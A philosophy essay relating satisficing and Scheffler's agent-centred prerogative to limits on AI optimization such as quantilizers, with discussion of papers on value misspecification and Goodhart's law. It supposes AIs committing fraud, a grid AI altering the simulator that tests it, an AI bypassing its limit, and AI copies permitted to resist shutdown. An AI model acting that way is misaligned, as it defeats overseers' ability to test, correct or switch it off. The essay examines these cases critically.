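Counting computing time as effort wouldn't help. Suppose the AI needs five seconds to prepare the fraud and six to prepare a much better honest plan, and the rule doesn't require more than four seconds of work. Under Slater's recipe, the AI could then choose the fraud.

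### Wanting enough and wanting the most

Tucker thinks philosophers have confused two ways of knowingly choosing less than the best. A satisficer, in his sense, wants only a certain amount of something and takes an option because it provides that amount. A "motivated submaximizer" wants as much as possible but accepts less because some other consideration counts against the best option.

That consideration can't just be a smaller amount of the same good. The $20,000 an auction would raise is no reason to choose it over a $25,000 gala, since the gala would raise that much too. But the volunteer's weekends do count in the auction's favor, because only the auction leaves them free.

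Tucker lists four common reasons for accepting less while wanting the most:

- There may be no best option, as when a genie offers any amount of well-being you care to name.
- The agent may have special ties to particular people, such as family.
- Two goods may have no common measure, so that getting the most of one means getting less of the other.
- The best outcome may require violating someone's rights.

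He argues that most supposed defences of satisficing, including Slote's, defend motivated submaximization or something close to it. Permissions based on people's own projects also belong in that category. The volunteer may care about raising as much as possible and still keep weekends free.

Designers who limit an AI's optimization are also motivated submaximizers in one respect. They can see which plan has the highest estimated proceeds, and they want the charity to have more money. But they pass over that plan because it might do hidden harm, which is a reason against it separate from how much it would raise.

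Designers who build restraint into an AI do not knowingly choose less of what they really want. Tucker's two categories cover only "transparent" situations, in which the agent knows all the options and how they rank. He sets ignorance aside because most philosophers already agree that it can excuse a choice that turns out not to be the best. The designers don't know how the AI's plans rank once hidden harm is counted, so their main reason for restraint is ignorance, which Tucker leaves out of the dispute about satisficing.

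An AI's aims can differ from those of its designers. An AI whose only ultimate aim is to raise $20,000 is a satisficer in Tucker's sense if it knowingly takes a lower-ranked plan because that plan raises enough. Its designers are not satisficers, because they gave it that aim as a means to a better result. Tucker makes the same point about people. Someone who learns to be content with enough because this makes life go as well as possible is still trying to get the most out of life.

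A quantilizer holds back because its designers had a reason to build it that way. It fits neither description, since it has no target amount and doesn't weigh proceeds against anything else.

### When the highest score may not be the best

The strength of that reason depends on how badly an AI's objective can mislead it. Three recent papers argue, from different assumptions, that the danger is serious.

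**One mistake can be catastrophic.** *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical researchers who compare an AI's values with human values and deploy the AI if the two are close enough. The paper defines the AI's values as catastrophic if the expected value for humans falls to the lowest possible level as the AI's power to optimize grows without limit.

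In the simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and humans rate each from 0 to 1. If no state rates a perfect 1, a check that allows the AI to be wrong about even one state can approve an AI with catastrophic values. One example is an AI that controls two railway switches.

| Setting | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
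| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The AI is right about three of the four settings and will always choose the crash.

The check is easier to pass safely when more states are rated perfect. If humans rate 10 of 1,000 states as perfect and distinguish between some of the others, the AI's values can be catastrophic only if it undervalues all 10 perfect states and overvalues a terrible one, which means being wrong about at least 11 states.

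In a second model, states and values vary continuously. A check that allows any error, however small, cannot rule out catastrophic values in this model, because an AI could agree with humans almost everywhere but give the highest value to a tiny region around the worst possible state.

Even an AI that cares about everything humans care about can weigh those things wrongly. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might still spend its whole budget on as many cheap meals as possible and leave every customer unhappy.

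These results show that catastrophic values can pass a check, but they don't show how often training would produce such values. Cross and colleagues point out that the values in their continuous proof are unnatural, and they expect most natural values that pass a strict check to be good.

They suggest quantilizers as one way forward, but a quantilizer would need a good base distribution here too. If all four railway settings were equally likely in the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would always choose the crash. If the base distribution were instead modelled on signallers who let trains crash 1 time in 10,000, the quantilizer would choose the crash 1 time in 1,000.

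**A safe objective may need too much information.** Marklund and colleagues ask how much designers would have to tell a highly capable AI to make a fixed objective safe. Their lower limit, in bits, is

(1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the AI might face, that it could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coin tosses. One comes up heads with a probability equal to the lowest acceptable value, and the other with a probability roughly equal to the value an arbitrary objective would achieve.

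If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The designers then need to supply at least 2.3 million bits (about 290 kilobytes) if p is one in a million, and at least about 290 terabytes if p is one in 10¹⁵. The conclusion depends heavily on how hard particular outcomes are to bring about.

The theorem assumes that the worth of one outcome gives no information about the worth of the others. It also assumes that designers fix the objective before the AI learns about its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs software for an electricity grid and has to reduce power cuts. It might relax the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code.

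Designers who noticed this could correct the objective. Marklund and colleagues therefore propose continual learning about human preferences as an alternative to limiting the AI's capabilities. They leave open how far their results apply to systems that stop learning after training and do not explicitly maximize anything when in use.

**A correct objective might not be enough.** Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give three reasons to reject the assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. The model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, training stops before it finds the best version of the model, and the training data cover only part of the world. For example, a model that has learned to recognize insects from photographs with leaves in the background may fail when the leaves are missing.

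Maier and colleagues combine this with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a proxy too far is harmful. They consider this outcome a plausible default for a general-purpose AI because it can go wrong in so many ways. Nobody can find in advance the point at which more optimization becomes harmful, so they call for a "principled limit", such as stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

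The mathematical results cover only certain kinds of distribution, so calling the harmful case a default is a judgement. Maier and colleagues also claim that such systems would escape human control, which assumes that capable AIs tend to seek power. Thorstad disputes that assumption.

In practice, designers also can't be sure that a proposed limit on optimization is low enough if they can't find the point where optimization becomes harmful. A quantilizer's bound on expected harm avoids this problem, though designers still have to estimate the harm of the base distribution.

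Together, the papers make a better case that pursuing the highest score can be disastrous than that it usually will be. This reason for restraint, like the case for random choice, is stronger for the charity than for the ambulance dispatcher.

### If the objective were perfect

Suppose the charity could measure exactly how good each plan would be, including every effect on donors. The volunteer could still keep the weekends free, because knowing that the $25,000 plan is better would not make it less of a sacrifice. But the designers would no longer have a reason to make the AI pass over the top-ranked plan.

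Even with a perfect measure, the AI would have to pursue that measure and predict the effects of its actions correctly, and the designers would need good evidence that it did both. Maier and colleagues' argument about training implies that uncertainty could remain even after someone had written down exactly the right objective.

Scheffler's prerogative always permits the best act, but a safety limit can keep an AI from reliably choosing it. In this respect, the limit looks more like an "agent-centred restriction", Scheffler's term for a rule that sometimes forbids bringing about the best outcome. One example is a rule against murdering one person to prevent five other murders. Scheffler finds such rules hard to justify, because if murder is so bad, it seems strange to forbid an act that would lead to fewer murders.

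A limit on optimization doesn't raise that puzzle, because it doesn't count the best outcome as wrong. A quantilizer that happens to draw the best plan is allowed to carry it out. The limit only prevents the AI from relying fully on a ranking that might have put a disaster first.

We would also judge the two agents differently for going further. A volunteer who gives up the weekends deserves praise, but an AI that bypassed its limit to raise another $5,000 would have malfunctioned. This would be true even if the plan turned out well, because its designers could no longer rely on the limit when the top-ranked plan involved fraud.

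### Acting on a user's behalf

The person using an AI has free time to protect, even though the AI does not. Suppose the volunteer asks an AI for a plan that raises at least $20,000 and leaves the weekends free. It is morally permissible for the volunteer to choose such a plan, so it seems permissible for the AI to recommend it.

This is a good reason for an AI not to hold its users to a stricter standard than morality requires. An assistant that refused to book a holiday because the money would do more good elsewhere would ignore the user's right to make that choice.

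However, like a lower target, the volunteer's permission doesn't make the AI optimize less. If it looks for the fastest way to raise $20,000, it might recommend the fraud because a dishonest letter takes only an afternoon to write.

The volunteer can also give up the permission by telling the AI to raise as much as possible. An AI whose restraint came only from its user's prerogative would then have no restraint left, even though a flawed objective would be more dangerous than before.

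An AI can reduce the options its user is morally permitted to choose. The volunteer was permitted to decline to raise the extra $5,000 because doing so would take ten weekends. If the AI can do all that work overnight, the volunteer would sacrifice almost nothing by accepting the better plan. By Scheffler's formula, the volunteer should accept it, provided it really is better.

Scheffler suggests that someone who makes a promise ordinarily gives up the right to put their own interests ahead of the other person's. For example, a fundraiser who has agreed to run a charity's auction can't cancel it to go to a concert, though they might be allowed to cancel it if this did more good overall. If an AI's position is like the fundraiser's, working for a user reduces its freedom to do less than its best, even if it has interests of its own.

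### An AI with interests of its own

If some future AI had interests, doing what is best might require a real sacrifice from it. Scheffler's argument could then apply to it directly, if it also had its own point of view in the sense that people do.

Those interests wouldn't have to be selfish. In *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, Bennett (1989) notes that Scheffler's permission covers whatever an agent naturally wants, including another person's well-being at the expense of the general good. An AI that cared deeply about its user might therefore be allowed to favour that user over everyone else.

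Autonomy may also justify doing less than the best. White (2017), in *The Centrality of One's Own Life*, examines whether people may favour themselves because autonomous agents need a significant range of options. The same argument might apply to an AI that could direct its own life. Having many plans open to it would not be enough for a quantilizer to qualify, since it picks among them at random.

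The promise argument is weaker for such an AI than for a human fundraiser. Scheffler limits it to obligations people take on voluntarily, and an AI that its developers built and trained for a job never agreed to do that job.

But a prerogative would not make the AI safe. If the AI cared about proving theorems, it could spend less effort on the charity and more on mathematics, with no limit on how hard it pursued mathematics. Under Scheffler's original formula with M at 10, it would be allowed to take the charity's computers whenever the overall loss was no more than ten times what it would give up by leaving them alone.

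The permission could also become very large. Suppose a million copies of an AI count as a single agent, and each would lose one unit of well-being if people switched them off. With M at 10, they would be permitted to resist unless switching them off would make the world more than ten million units better, after counting their own loss. Human prerogatives cause less trouble partly because one person usually has only one life at stake.

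An AI that wanted exactly what is best would sacrifice nothing by doing it, so it would not need a prerogative. But to train such an AI, designers would have to specify what is best and make the AI want it, and their uncertainty about whether they can do this is what led them to limit AI optimization.

If AIs have interests, people may owe them something for their work. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying AIs mainly to secure their cooperation, but payment would also be one way to meet this obligation. Designers would still need to limit how hard an AI could pursue its interests, especially if they didn't know exactly what those interests were.
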